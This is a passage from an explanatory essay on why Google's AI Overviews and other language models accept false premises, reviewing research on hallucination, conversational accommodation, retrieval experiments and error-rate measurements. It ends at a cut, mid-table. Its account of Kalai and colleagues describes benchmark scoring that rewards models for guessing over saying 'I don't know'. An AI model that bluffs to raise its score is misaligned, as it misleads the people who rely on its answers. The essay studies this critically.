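In its report on the idioms, Engadget made the critics' case that the system had wrongly treated "You can't lick a badger twice" as an established phrase. The system took a "noble stab at an assigned task" without first checking that the saying existed. On this account, a search for a phrase followed by "meaning" sets the task. The answer can be fluent and even clever, because the error comes before the writing starts.

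Greg Jenner, who posted the badger example, explained why this matters to people who aren't playing games. As Android Authority paraphrases him, people use Google to check a quotation, verify a source or track down something they only partly remember. A person who half remembers a proverb types much the same words as a prankster who has invented one. For example, someone who has heard "A bad workman blames his spade" might search to find out whether that is right. A useful answer would give the usual wording, which has "tools" instead of "spade". An overview that explained the spade version as a well-known saying would confirm the mistake. Google's description of such searches as unrealistic is therefore wrong in an important class of cases.

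People can also build their opinions into a question without meaning to. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reports two controlled experiments that compared conventional web search with conversational search powered by a language model. Participants who used the conversational system asked more questions aimed at confirming what they already thought, which could lead them to see less opposing material and become more polarised. Adding references had little effect on how selectively they read. The experiments tested opinions rather than false premises, and used chat-style search rather than a summary above a list of links, but they suggest that ordinary users ask leading questions as well as pranksters do, and that links alone may not counteract the effect.

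*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation of why a language model would go along with a question that has a false premise. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The team traces this behaviour to two stages, first when a model learns language and then when developers refine and test it.

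In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained in the standard way will make some errors even if that text contains none. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model that cannot reliably tell valid statements from plausible errors will also produce errors when it writes. Their basic result is

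err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it would misjudge in a test that is half valid statements and half errors. |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and standard pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

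A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the second stage, post-training, discourages this because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 10% chance of being correct, it earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of being correct is above zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who want a high score have a reason to produce a model that guesses.

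They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point, so the model should respond "I don't know". At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

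Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, citing several earlier studies, but say that it does not remove the incentive to guess. Tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else still reward guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer, which is roughly what happens in a data void. A developer who tuned a search assistant on such tests would be encouraging it to guess in those cases.

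The argument does not show that this happened with AI Overviews. Kalai and colleagues tested no search product and had no information on how Google scores its own. Google describes rewarding AI Mode for accuracy and support, which creates a different incentive. The argument also fits false premises poorly, because it concerns a model that is unsure of the answer. A model may have learned that tigers don't lay eggs and still give a number when asked how many they lay. If a test included the tiger question and counted "they don't lay eggs" as correct, one-or-nothing scoring would reward the correction. For false premises, the content of the tests may therefore matter more than the scoring rule. A model that is given only answerable questions gets no practice at rejecting a false premise, although Kalai and colleagues do not make this point.

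The critics' wider claim, that Google built the system to answer and not to check, is too strong. Some invented sayings produced no overview, and after the hot-dog hoax became known, Google's overview corrected the premise of Gizmodo's question. Google evidently has some means of stopping or correcting a bad answer. The evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that these checks are unreliable and a failed check leaves no visible trace in the answer. More checking could also mean rejecting more true premises, as happened in the Yo-Yo Ma answer.

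### The interpretive defence

Some of the idiom answers are quite good. Even Engadget, while mocking them, called the badger explanation a "logical attempt". In the overviews, "Rope won't pull a dead fish" meant that force alone cannot achieve something that needs cooperation, and "Eat the biggest chalupa first" was advice to begin a large task with its largest part. A person asked about these phrases might say much the same. Interpreting unfamiliar expressions is also useful, because people meet them in novels, songs and translations, and no dictionary lists them all. On this view, Google needed only to change the wording from "this is an idiom that means" to "this could mean".

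Philosophers of language call what the helpful listener is doing "accommodation". Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that some sentences are acceptable only if the people in the conversation take certain things for granted. "The king of France is bald", for instance, requires the assumption that France has exactly one king. Lewis pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to go wrong by saying something that needs a missing assumption, because the assumption usually "springs into existence" as soon as someone says the sentence, provided that nobody objects. This is why it sounds odd to say that all Fred's children are asleep and that Fred has children. The first half has already established that he has children, so the second half adds nothing.

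Under what Lewis called the rule of accommodation, when someone says something that requires an assumption not already in place, the assumption comes into place at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. He contrasted conversation with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, known as balls. If the batter walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count is still three. In conversation, however, what people take for granted tends to shift so that whatever someone has just said becomes acceptable.

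The badger search works the same way. Asking what the phrase means assumes that it has a meaning. Nobody knows every saying, so a listener who has never heard this one has little reason to doubt that it exists. Going along with the speaker is polite and usually right. The linguist Lauri Karttunen went further in 1974, writing that a listener is "entitled and expected" to add whatever assumptions a sentence needs (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If people converse this way, a model that has learned from their writing might do so too. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use accommodation to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

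But people accommodate new information presented as already known only if it is not contentious or otherwise remarkable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of someone who says, "I have to take my dog to the vet." A listener who didn't know about the dog will probably accept that there is one, but is less likely to accept a penguin without comment. To test whether language models make this distinction, Sieker and colleagues wrote questions in German that falsely placed politicians at the conferences of rival parties. They chose situations implausible enough that a person would be expected to object, so a model that often accepted them could not be defended on the ground that a person would have done the same. GPT-4o accepted about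 10% of them, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, accepted about 92%.

*Lewis*, a set of MIT lecture notes on Lewis's paper, raises a related doubt. A sentence may lead listeners to fill a gap in what they take for granted, but it is less clear that it leads them to give up something they already believe. An unfamiliar idiom leaves such a gap, whereas several of the other questions, such as those about tiger eggs or a daily ration of rocks, conflict with what almost any listener already knows. The interpretive defence therefore does little to justify an overview that accepts their premises.

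Even for the idioms, the comparison with a listener has weaknesses. A listener has good reason to believe people who mention their dog, because they know whether they have one. People who look up a saying are often unsure whether they have it right, which may be why they are searching. Google also had information that a listener would lack, since its results page showed no matches for the exact words. Finally, accommodation does not require stating the assumption as fact, as an overview does when it calls a phrase an idiom. Lewis allowed that people may take something for granted merely "for the sake of the argument".

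Sarkar objects more broadly to excusing a wrong answer by finding a context in which it would be right. One example is the claim that 9.11 is higher than 9.9, which is true of software versions. He calls such explanations brittle, because spelling out the intended context may not correct the answer, while a small change of wording that adds no context often does. He also objects that they shift the blame to users for not saying what they meant. This second objection applies to the interpretive defence if it depends on assuming that anyone who typed "meaning" wanted a creative reading, but not if the answer says plainly that it is offering one.

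### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts overlap in places, and Google can be right about the rocks answer while its critics are right about the badger answer. But the accounts lead to different predictions, some of which are testable.

If Google is right that top results keep a model from making things up, a model with search should accept fewer false premises than the same model without it. The critics' account allows for the opposite, because pages that share words with the question, like the article on thunder and spilt milk, could make a false premise look better supported than it did before. Studies showing that search reduces hallucinations in general don't settle this, because their questions may contain few or no false premises. A fair test would ask the same model the same false-premise questions with search on and off.

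It is harder for outsiders to establish how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Google can point out that any particular strange query is rare, and Jenner that people often check things they half remember. Both can be right, since many rare queries may add up to a common type of search. Google holds the search logs that would show how many there are. Researchers mostly have to type questions into the public page. Sap, a researcher interviewed for The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), defended this as a good method and the only one available, saying that such products don't typically give researchers a more controlled way to query them. The method can show how an overview responds to a chosen question, but not how many people ask similar questions.

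The accounts also differ on how much each fix should solve. Google says it makes changes that help with broad groups of queries, including ones nobody has tried yet, rather than correcting queries one by one. If the causes are separate, as Reid's list implies, a better satire filter should fix the errors caused by satire, and a better nonsense detector should fix those caused by invented sayings. But if the critics are right that the system does not reliably check premises, each fix would stop one kind of mistake and the same problem would appear in another form. New examples of a known failure test this better than the original queries, which Google may have blocked.

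The remaining disagreement is about what a good answer would be, and measurements alone cannot resolve it. Google's explanation of data voids suggests showing no overview when the web has little on the subject. In Jenner's example of a half-remembered proverb, the person needs a correction, because they would learn nothing about the spade from a page of loosely matching links. The interpretive defence supports giving a guess that is clearly labelled as one.

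## Does retrieval make a model accept more false premises?

Giving a model the same false-premise questions with search on and off tests Google's account against its critics'. Researchers have done this, with mixed results. In one experiment, seven of nine models abstained less often on false premises when they could search, most of them by a few percentage points. In another, four of eight models got better at identifying false premises with search, and the other four got worse.

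Xie and colleagues, who ran the nine-model experiment, give an example of how a search can mislead a model. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to "List two dragons that cotton rat can eat." Without search, it replied that cotton rats mainly eat plants and that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, which are real lizards, and said that both can eat small rodents. The new answer had the dragons eating the rat, and it no longer mentioned that the dragons in the question might not exist.

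The example fits a four-step explanation of how retrieval could make premise acceptance more likely:

1. The query carries the premise into the search. The search engine receives "dragons" as a word to match, with nothing to mark it as doubtful.
2. Ranking favours pages that share words with the query, such as pages about water dragons.
3. Few pages state that something does not exist. Probably nobody has published a page explaining that cotton rats do not eat dragons.
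4. The model takes the retrieved text as a sign that the question has an answer, and writes one.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The evidence for each step

There is little evidence about how the query's wording affects this. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a question as a logical form, a formal statement of its content, before looking up facts and again before checking the premise. G-Retriever, a system that answers from a network of linked facts, detected only 37.78% of false premises when it used the original wording at either stage, markedly fewer than when it used logical forms at both. Its overall accuracy was still 91.11% because it correctly accepted questions with true premises. The result suggests that wording matters, but a network of facts is very different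 from the web.

Newer tests could provide better evidence. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) introduces 3,610 altered search questions, some with a false premise and others with a mistaken belief or an irrelevant sentence. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) covers systems that search in several steps. Its false-premise questions begin with sound steps that lead to a person or thing, then assume something false about it, so a system that checked only its first query would miss the mistake.

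Ranking does better than the explanation suggests, at least when a page contradicting the premise exists. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 test questions generated from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. A fifth of the questions have a false premise, made by changing a detail such as a surname or a date. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo" might become "C. Smith". To reject the premise, a system needs to find the source cited for the original sentence.

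Do and colleagues scored four retrieval methods out of 100 on how high they ranked the needed pages in the first five results. BM25, which matches words, scored 56.4 on false-premise questions and 56.0 on ordinary one-step questions. BGE-M3, which compares meanings, scored 66.5 and 65.2. An OpenAI method had the largest gap, scoring 59.2 on false-premise questions and 64.5 on ordinary ones, but the gap disappeared when a second model reordered the results. A question with one wrong surname still shares most of its words with the page that corrects it, so matching words can help to expose the mistake. However, the researchers made sure their collection contained such a page, and there may not be one for an invented saying.

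Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label how often the documents retrieved by five models cast doubt on a question. For unanswerable questions, 13% to 22% of the documents gave some reason not to answer, such as a contradiction or a statement that nobody knows, compared with 5% to 8% for answerable questions. Such documents are a useful warning because they are about three times as common when the question has no answer, but most retrieved documents contain no warning. The models also retrieved 1.8 to 2.5 times as many documents for the unanswerable questions, which suggests that they often searched again when they didn't find an answer.

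These figures cover questions with unknown answers and missing details as well as false premises, and retrieved pages may reveal the problem in some of these questions more often than in others. For example, a page about a future World Cup may well mention that nobody has won it yet, but a page about water dragons is unlikely to mention that cotton rats don't eat mythical ones.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) indirectly supports the last step, from retrieved text to an answer. The study used school maths problems and involved no search. Each question contained a claim that the rest of the problem did not support, and only some of these claims let the model calculate an answer. In an invented example, a problem says that Anna baked 12 cakes and then asks how much she earned. The model can calculate $36 if the question adds that she sold them for $3 each, but not if it adds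 only that she sold them at a market, because the price is still missing.

Models flagged the unsupported claim 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it, and committed to an answer 9 to 37 points more often. A missing price seems to make models more likely to flag a problem, and that effect disappears once something fills the gap. This may be sensible behaviour, because nobody had told the models to reject such claims, and the question can reasonably be read as asking what follows from them. The study did not test retrieved pages, but if they can fill a gap in the same way, a page that gives a number of rocks would make the false premise harder to notice.

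Training may also teach a model to rely on search results. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) added search queries and results to the text that small models first learned language from. They filtered the results by how many words each shared with the passage that followed, so the models mostly learned from searches that had been useful. After further training, these models followed retrieved statements that contradicted established facts more often than similar models that had first learned from ordinary text. The researchers present this as a strength, since facts change and models should be able to accept updates, but it is a weakness when the retrieved page is satire.

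Larger models don't accept everything they retrieve, but some models evidently abstain much more reliably than others when the results are poor. In tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 left 1.8% of questions unanswered when the search found all the necessary pages and 26.5% when it did not, while its wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%. Meta's Llama-4-Scout also abstained more often after an incomplete search, but its wrong answers rose from 25.7% to 36.6%.

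### What a missing match is worth

Android Authority noticed that no exact match for the saying appeared beside Google's explanations. A missing match is a clue that a saying is invented, but the strength of that clue depends partly on how many people search for invented sayings, which outsiders don't know. An example with assumed numbers shows the calculation.

Suppose Google receives 10,000 searches for a phrase followed by "meaning", 9,500 for real sayings and 500 for invented ones. Suppose also that it finds no exact match for 2% of the real sayings and 95% of the invented ones. It would then have no match for 190 real sayings and 475 invented ones, so about 29% of the unmatched phrases would be real.

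Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(real | no match) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29

Finding no match lowers the chance that the saying is real from 95% to 29%, and finding one raises it to 99.7%. A system loses this information if it always passes its nearest results to the model without indicating whether any of them matched. A search for the saying about a swan and a hurricane returns articles about black swans whether or not the saying exists, so the presence of those articles is no reason to change the 95% estimate.

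The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of the phrases were invented, a phrase with no match would still have a 68% chance of being real. If 13% were invented, the chance would fall to 12%. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) is the source of the 13% figure. It found a false assumption in about that share of 100 questions from a collection of chatbot conversations. The figure is only a rough guide, because people may ask chatbots and search engines different things, and few of the 100 questions were probably about sayings.

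Half-remembered sayings also make a missing match weaker evidence that a phrase is invented. Suppose 12% of the real sayings, instead of 2%, have no exact match because people get the wording wrong. If 5% of the phrases are still invented, a phrase with no match has a 71% chance of being a real saying or a garbled version of one. It then makes more sense to look for a similar saying, as with the workman who blames his spade, than to tell the searcher they made it up.

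### The same questions with and without search

Xie and colleagues used 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. Of the 1,188, 192 had false premises, and each of these was paired with an answerable question. In the search condition, a model could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times, and each search returned three passages of about 100 words. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response abstained, and correcting the premise counted as abstaining.

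The table gives the abstention rate on the 192 false-premise questions.

| Model | Without search | With search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 61.1% | −6.3 |
| o4-mini | 65.3% | 60.0% | −5.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.2% | 65.8% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69.3% | 68.2% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 63.5% | 65.1% | +1.6 |
| Hermes3-3B | 83.4% | 33.7% | −49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 64.2% | −13.5 |
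| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 62.7% | −5.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 67.9% | 65.3% | −2.6 |
| Mean | 69.6% | 60.7% | −8.9 |

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall in the mean. Without it, the mean falls from 67.8% to 64.1%. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B as well, the only other model of that size, reduces the fall to 2.4 points, from 66.4% to 64.0%, an average of fewer than five of the 192 questions per model. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Think abstained slightly more often with search. The experiment gives good evidence that search can badly affect some small models, but much weaker evidence of a general effect on large ones.

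Without search, Hermes3-3B correctly answered only 24.0% of the paired questions that did have answers, so its high abstention rate may partly reflect a general tendency not to answer rather than an ability to recognise false premises. With search, it answered 56.8% of these questions correctly. Search seems to have made it more likely to answer any question, including those about things that do not exist.

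Xie and colleagues report that search improved answer accuracy by 24.0% and reduced abstention accuracy by 12.8%. These relative changes cover all three kinds of unanswerable question. The mean share of correct answers rose by 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the mean abstention rate fell by 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. For the questions paired with false premises, correct answers rose by 14.5 points, more than abstention fell. A developer who looked only at the combined score would conclude that search had helped, and it probably would help most searchers.

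The models could search but did not have to. Across six of them, correctly handled questions averaged only 0.62 searches each, so many responses in the search condition must have involved no search. AI Overviews draw on web pages, so retrieval might affect them more than these averages suggest. It might also affect them less, because Google's search engine and models are different and the tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

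The scoring is also imperfect. A human agreed with the automatic judge on 84 of 100 sampled responses. In ten of the 16 disagreements, the judge counted an abstention that the human did not, so the true abstention rates may be a little lower. Some of the questions are debatable. One asks where the Star of Bethlehem is, which Xie and colleagues treat as a false premise because no location is agreed. After a search, GPT-4o-mini pointed to the silver star in the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem. This counts as a failure, though a tourist may have been asking about that star.

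In a further test, o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, could use its own search tool. As the maximum number of searches rose from 0 to 19, the share of all the unanswerable questions that it declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on the other questions improved most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven.

### How the retrieved pages change the result

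Xie and colleagues also gave six of the models different collections to search. The table shows the mean results across all three kinds of unanswerable question because the researchers did not report false premises separately. The row without search shows the mean of the six models' earlier scores.

| What the models could search | Correct answers | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
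| Nothing | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| C5, a noisy web collection without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| The live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

The live web, the source closest to what Google searches, gave the most correct answers and the fewest abstentions. It reduced abstentions by about six points, compared with a little over two for current Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues suggest that the web returns so many mixed signals that a model struggles to recognise an unanswerable question. Some of the difference may be because Wikipedia has an entry on most subjects people ask about but few pages of jokes, hoaxes or fan fiction.

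Surprisingly, the models abstained as well with the noisy collection as with current Wikipedia, although they used about 3.6 times as much computation for each correct response. Consistently useless results may serve as evidence that something is wrong with the question. If so, the most dangerous results for a false-premise question are those that seem to answer it.

The balance of evidence in the retrieved documents affected how often the models abstained much more than the collection did. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by how many of the retrieved documents were "negative", meaning they gave a reason not to answer. When no documents were negative, the six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the questions. They abstained on 36% to 57% when some but at most half were negative, 72% to 84% when most but not all were, and 89% to 99% when all were.

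The published table does not show how many questions were in each group. Its caption describes the second percentage beside each of these results as the share of questions in that group, but the four values for each model add up to about 200%, which is impossible for shares of the same questions. The values run from 0% through roughly 33% and 67% to 100%, so they are more likely the average share of negative documents.

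The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions. When a question is about a famous mystery, searches tend to find pages explaining that nobody knows the answer, and models have also learned this in training. The labels are also crude. The paper describes the other documents as supporting an answer, but the judge was asked only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, so an irrelevant page would have counted as support. When the researchers added ten artificial negative documents to the collection for every question, mean abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because searches often failed to return them.

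### When a page contradicts the premise

Do and colleagues tested how models respond to false premises when the necessary correction exists. Each model answered once without documents and once with the top five documents from a search. The instructions encouraged brief answers and allowed "I don't know" or "False premise question". The table shows how often the models identified the false premises.

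| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 31% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 22.8% |

The paper says that false premises were hard for all the models, "particularly in the absence of retrieval", but only half of them did better with retrieval. The two GPT-5 models improved by about 27 points each, and four other models got worse. The results for Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 need careful interpretation because both tended to label any question a false premise. Their scores may have fallen partly because the documents made them apply that label less indiscriminately.

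The scores are much lower than those in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, partly because they measure something narrower. A model that said "I don't know" about an obscure fossil got no credit from Do and colleagues, but Xie and colleagues would have counted the same reply as a success. GPT-5's score may therefore have risen partly because it corrected premises where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, and a fall in the table does not always mean that a model accepted more false premises. The results do show that documents can help a capable model say what is wrong with a question, but even GPT-5 still missed about half of the false premises. Some of those misses may have occurred because the search did not return the right page.

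Reasoning before answering seems to help with this task. The three models with clear gains all do it, although DeepSeek-R1 does too and got worse. A model has to compare the name or date in the question with the one in the document, and it can easily skip this step if it answers quickly. But in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high slightly reduced abstention, from 46.6% to 45.4%. Extra reasoning may be more useful when the documents contradict the question than when they are only irrelevant.

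*Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023), an older study of health claims, found a similar contrast in a commercial product. It tested four systems in October 2023, including GPT-4 without search and Bing Copilot, which combined GPT-4 with web search. The queries ranged from neutral questions, such as "Are vegetarians unaffected by COVID?", to demands for an article raising awareness of the supposed fact.

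For false claims already in circulation, Bing Copilot's answers varied less with the user's wording than GPT-4's did. Bing supported 23% of the claims when the wording was neutral and 28% in response to the strongest demands, while GPT-4 went from 28% to 60%. Kaur and colleagues suggest that Bing kept basing its answers on web pages that did not change with the user's confidence. This gives some support to Google's account, and it suggests that stating a belief may add little to the effect of a premise already in the query. But Microsoft could have changed more than the search tool when it built Copilot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

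Search gave less protection against claims that the researchers had invented, such as that a liquid-only diet helps manage depression. Nobody had reason to write about these claims, whereas fact-checkers had examined the circulating ones. Bing Copilot agreed with about half of the invented claims even when the question was neutral. When the demands were strongest, it agreed with 71%, and GPT-4 agreed with 84%. Retrieved pages could also cause errors. Of 100 Bing answers that supported a false claim after a neutral question, 24 did so without qualification, largely because the retrieved article made the same claim. These systems are now out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

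### When search helps and when it harms

Some methods of checking search results overlook that a page may fail to answer a question for a good reason. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google researchers, defines a question's context as sufficient if the retrieved information allows at least one plausible answer. The answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true, because a system in use has no list of true answers to compare it with.

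This definition works well for ordinary questions but can favour the wrong page when the premise is false. A spoof wildlife guide that says tigers lay up to six eggs provides sufficient context for the question about tiger eggs. A zoo page about cubs gives no number of eggs and might count as insufficient, although it is the page needed to answer correctly. A system that searched again whenever the context was insufficient could reject the zoo page and stop at the spoof.

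Joren and colleagues did not test such cases. They used questions from FreshQA, a test set published in 2023, but left out its false-premise questions. Their results still show that retrieval can make a model much more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this was an improvement, since the questions had answers and the models got more of them right. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. These models are also old, and their successors may be more cautious.

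Search is most likely to help when the results include a page that contradicts the premise and the model compares that page with the question. This can happen, for example, when a question about a well-documented event contains a wrong surname or date. Search is most likely to harm when the results include an apparent answer and nothing that casts doubt on it, as with the rocks and the hot-dog contest. Germain had only just published his hot-dog claim, so a model without search could not have repeated it.

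Retrieval's effect on invented idioms is harder to judge because none of these experiments tested them with search on and off. The model might have given the same explanations without searching.

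## How often ordinary searches are affected

Google's general defence is that almost nobody makes the searches behind the famous failures. Testing this would require a count of Google searches that contain a false premise, and none appears to be public.

The number of bad answers depends on how many searches contain a false premise, how often an AI Overview appears for them and how often the overview treats the premise as true. Outside researchers have measured approximations of each, but with different questions and often with other AI systems. Their results can be used to test extreme claims but not to calculate a reliable total.

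### One in 7 million

The smallest figure in the debate comes from Google's *AI Overviews*, the May 2024 post about the rocks and glue answers, which reports fewer than one content-policy violation per 7 million unique queries on which an overview appeared. It describes violations as overviews with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". That probably excludes harmless errors, such as a release date for a film that doesn't exist or an invented meaning for "You can't lick a badger twice". Advice to eat a rock a day might count, but the post doesn't mention whether it did.

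The rate also depends on how Google looked for violations. The post gives the figure just after describing how the company monitors feedback and external reports, and doesn't mention checking a random sample. If Google relied on reports, it would have missed any violation that nobody reported. The rate is also based on unique queries, so a search made by a million people counts the same as a search made once.

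The figure is reasonable evidence that overviews rarely break Google's rules on harmful and obscene content, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong. If 9% of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's test, that would be 630,000 in every 7 million.

### How often an overview appears

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tracked the feature from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Each day their program collected popular or fast-rising searches in 19 subject categories from the US version of Google Trends. It entered each one into Google using a new browser with no search history, saved any AI Overview and downloaded most of the pages it cited.

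Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Questions starting with "how" produced an overview 84.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for "why" and 47.9% for "who". Questions made up less than 8% of the searches but accounted for 36% of the overviews.

The high rate of overviews for questions probably matters because people often express false premises as questions. Xu and colleagues identified questions by their first word, so they would have counted "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "How many rocks should I eat?" but not searches for invented idioms, such as "You can't lick a badger twice meaning". But longer searches also produced more overviews. Among searches that were not questions, the rate was 3.4% for two words and 38.7% for six or more.

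Xu and colleagues did not record whether each question's premise was true. Google tries not to show overviews for nonsensical searches, so overviews may appear for well under 64.7% of false-premise questions.

The sample is also biased toward popular searches, because a search has to be popular to trend. This excludes the rare searches that Google and its critics disagree about. A search to check a half-remembered proverb, for example, would almost never appear in the sample. Sport accounted for 51% of the searches, and only 278 were about health. The study gives a good picture of what happened to popular American searches that spring, but its sample poorly represents everything people type into Google.

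The researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with one another. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

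The true share is probably below 11%. The program did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook or other social platforms, and those pages may have contained some of the missing claims. If they supported every claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed before the program saved the pages.

This check measures whether the cited pages support an answer, not whether the answer is true, so the rocks answer would have passed. A correct statement that tigers don't lay eggs could fail if the overview cited only pages about salamanders.

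### The test for The New York Times

Oumi came closer to measuring errors by comparing AI Overviews with known answers. Each round of its test covered 4,326 searches, according to the Indian Express's shortened version of the New York Times article on the test. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after the change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives these figures as percentages of all searches instead of correct answers only, which makes the problem look slightly larger.

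Webb reports that the cited sources supported only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the larger study by Xu and colleagues. At least part of the gap comes from a difference in methods. Oumi compared each claim with the specific passages that Google's links pointed to, along with the page titles and addresses, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. Oumi could therefore count a claim as unsupported even if the support appeared elsewhere on the page.

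Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect real searches, and it also complained to The Deep View that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another. Webb replied that people had checked a sample of the automatic judgments. In 25 accurate overviews, the tool that looked for unsupported claims made no false positives and about 3% false negatives, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

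Webb notes that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual SimpleQA result on a version that Google has corrected, so bad questions probably don't explain most of the wrong answers. The objection about real searches is harder to dismiss. Sap, the outside researcher The Deep View interviewed, called it "somewhat valid".

The 9% error rate on SimpleQA may be too high for everyday questions. OpenAI's trainers wrote questions with a single "undisputable answer" that could not change over time. The questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older models, give a false answer, which made them harder than most factual searches.

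The requirement of one right answer is a bigger problem for measuring false-premise failures, because it removes false-premise questions from the test. A system could accept every false premise and still get full marks, but it would lose marks if it challenged premises too readily, as Google's did when it denied that Yo-Yo Ma was in the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The 91% figure is therefore useful evidence about questions with sound premises, but almost no evidence about questions with false ones.

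The test also led to very large estimates of the number of wrong answers. Sims gives more than 57 million an hour, based on about 5 trillion Google searches a year. That is 10% of all searches, so the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. If 13.7% of searches did, as in the study of trending queries, and 9% of those overviews were wrong, the total would be about 7 million an hour. However, neither percentage comes from a representative sample of searches.

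### False premises in real questions

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) studied about 8,400 questions that people had asked for their own reasons on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators used the most popular reply to each question to decide whether it contained a false premise, and about 25% of the questions did.

One person asked how power plants store current, but they don't store it. Another asked why the equal and opposite reaction in Newton's law doesn't cancel out every action. This assumes both forces act on the same object, but they act on different ones. These look like sincere mistakes by people trying to understand something, and an answer that accepted the premise would leave them more confused.

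Other collections give lower figures:

| Where the questions came from | Share with a false premise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
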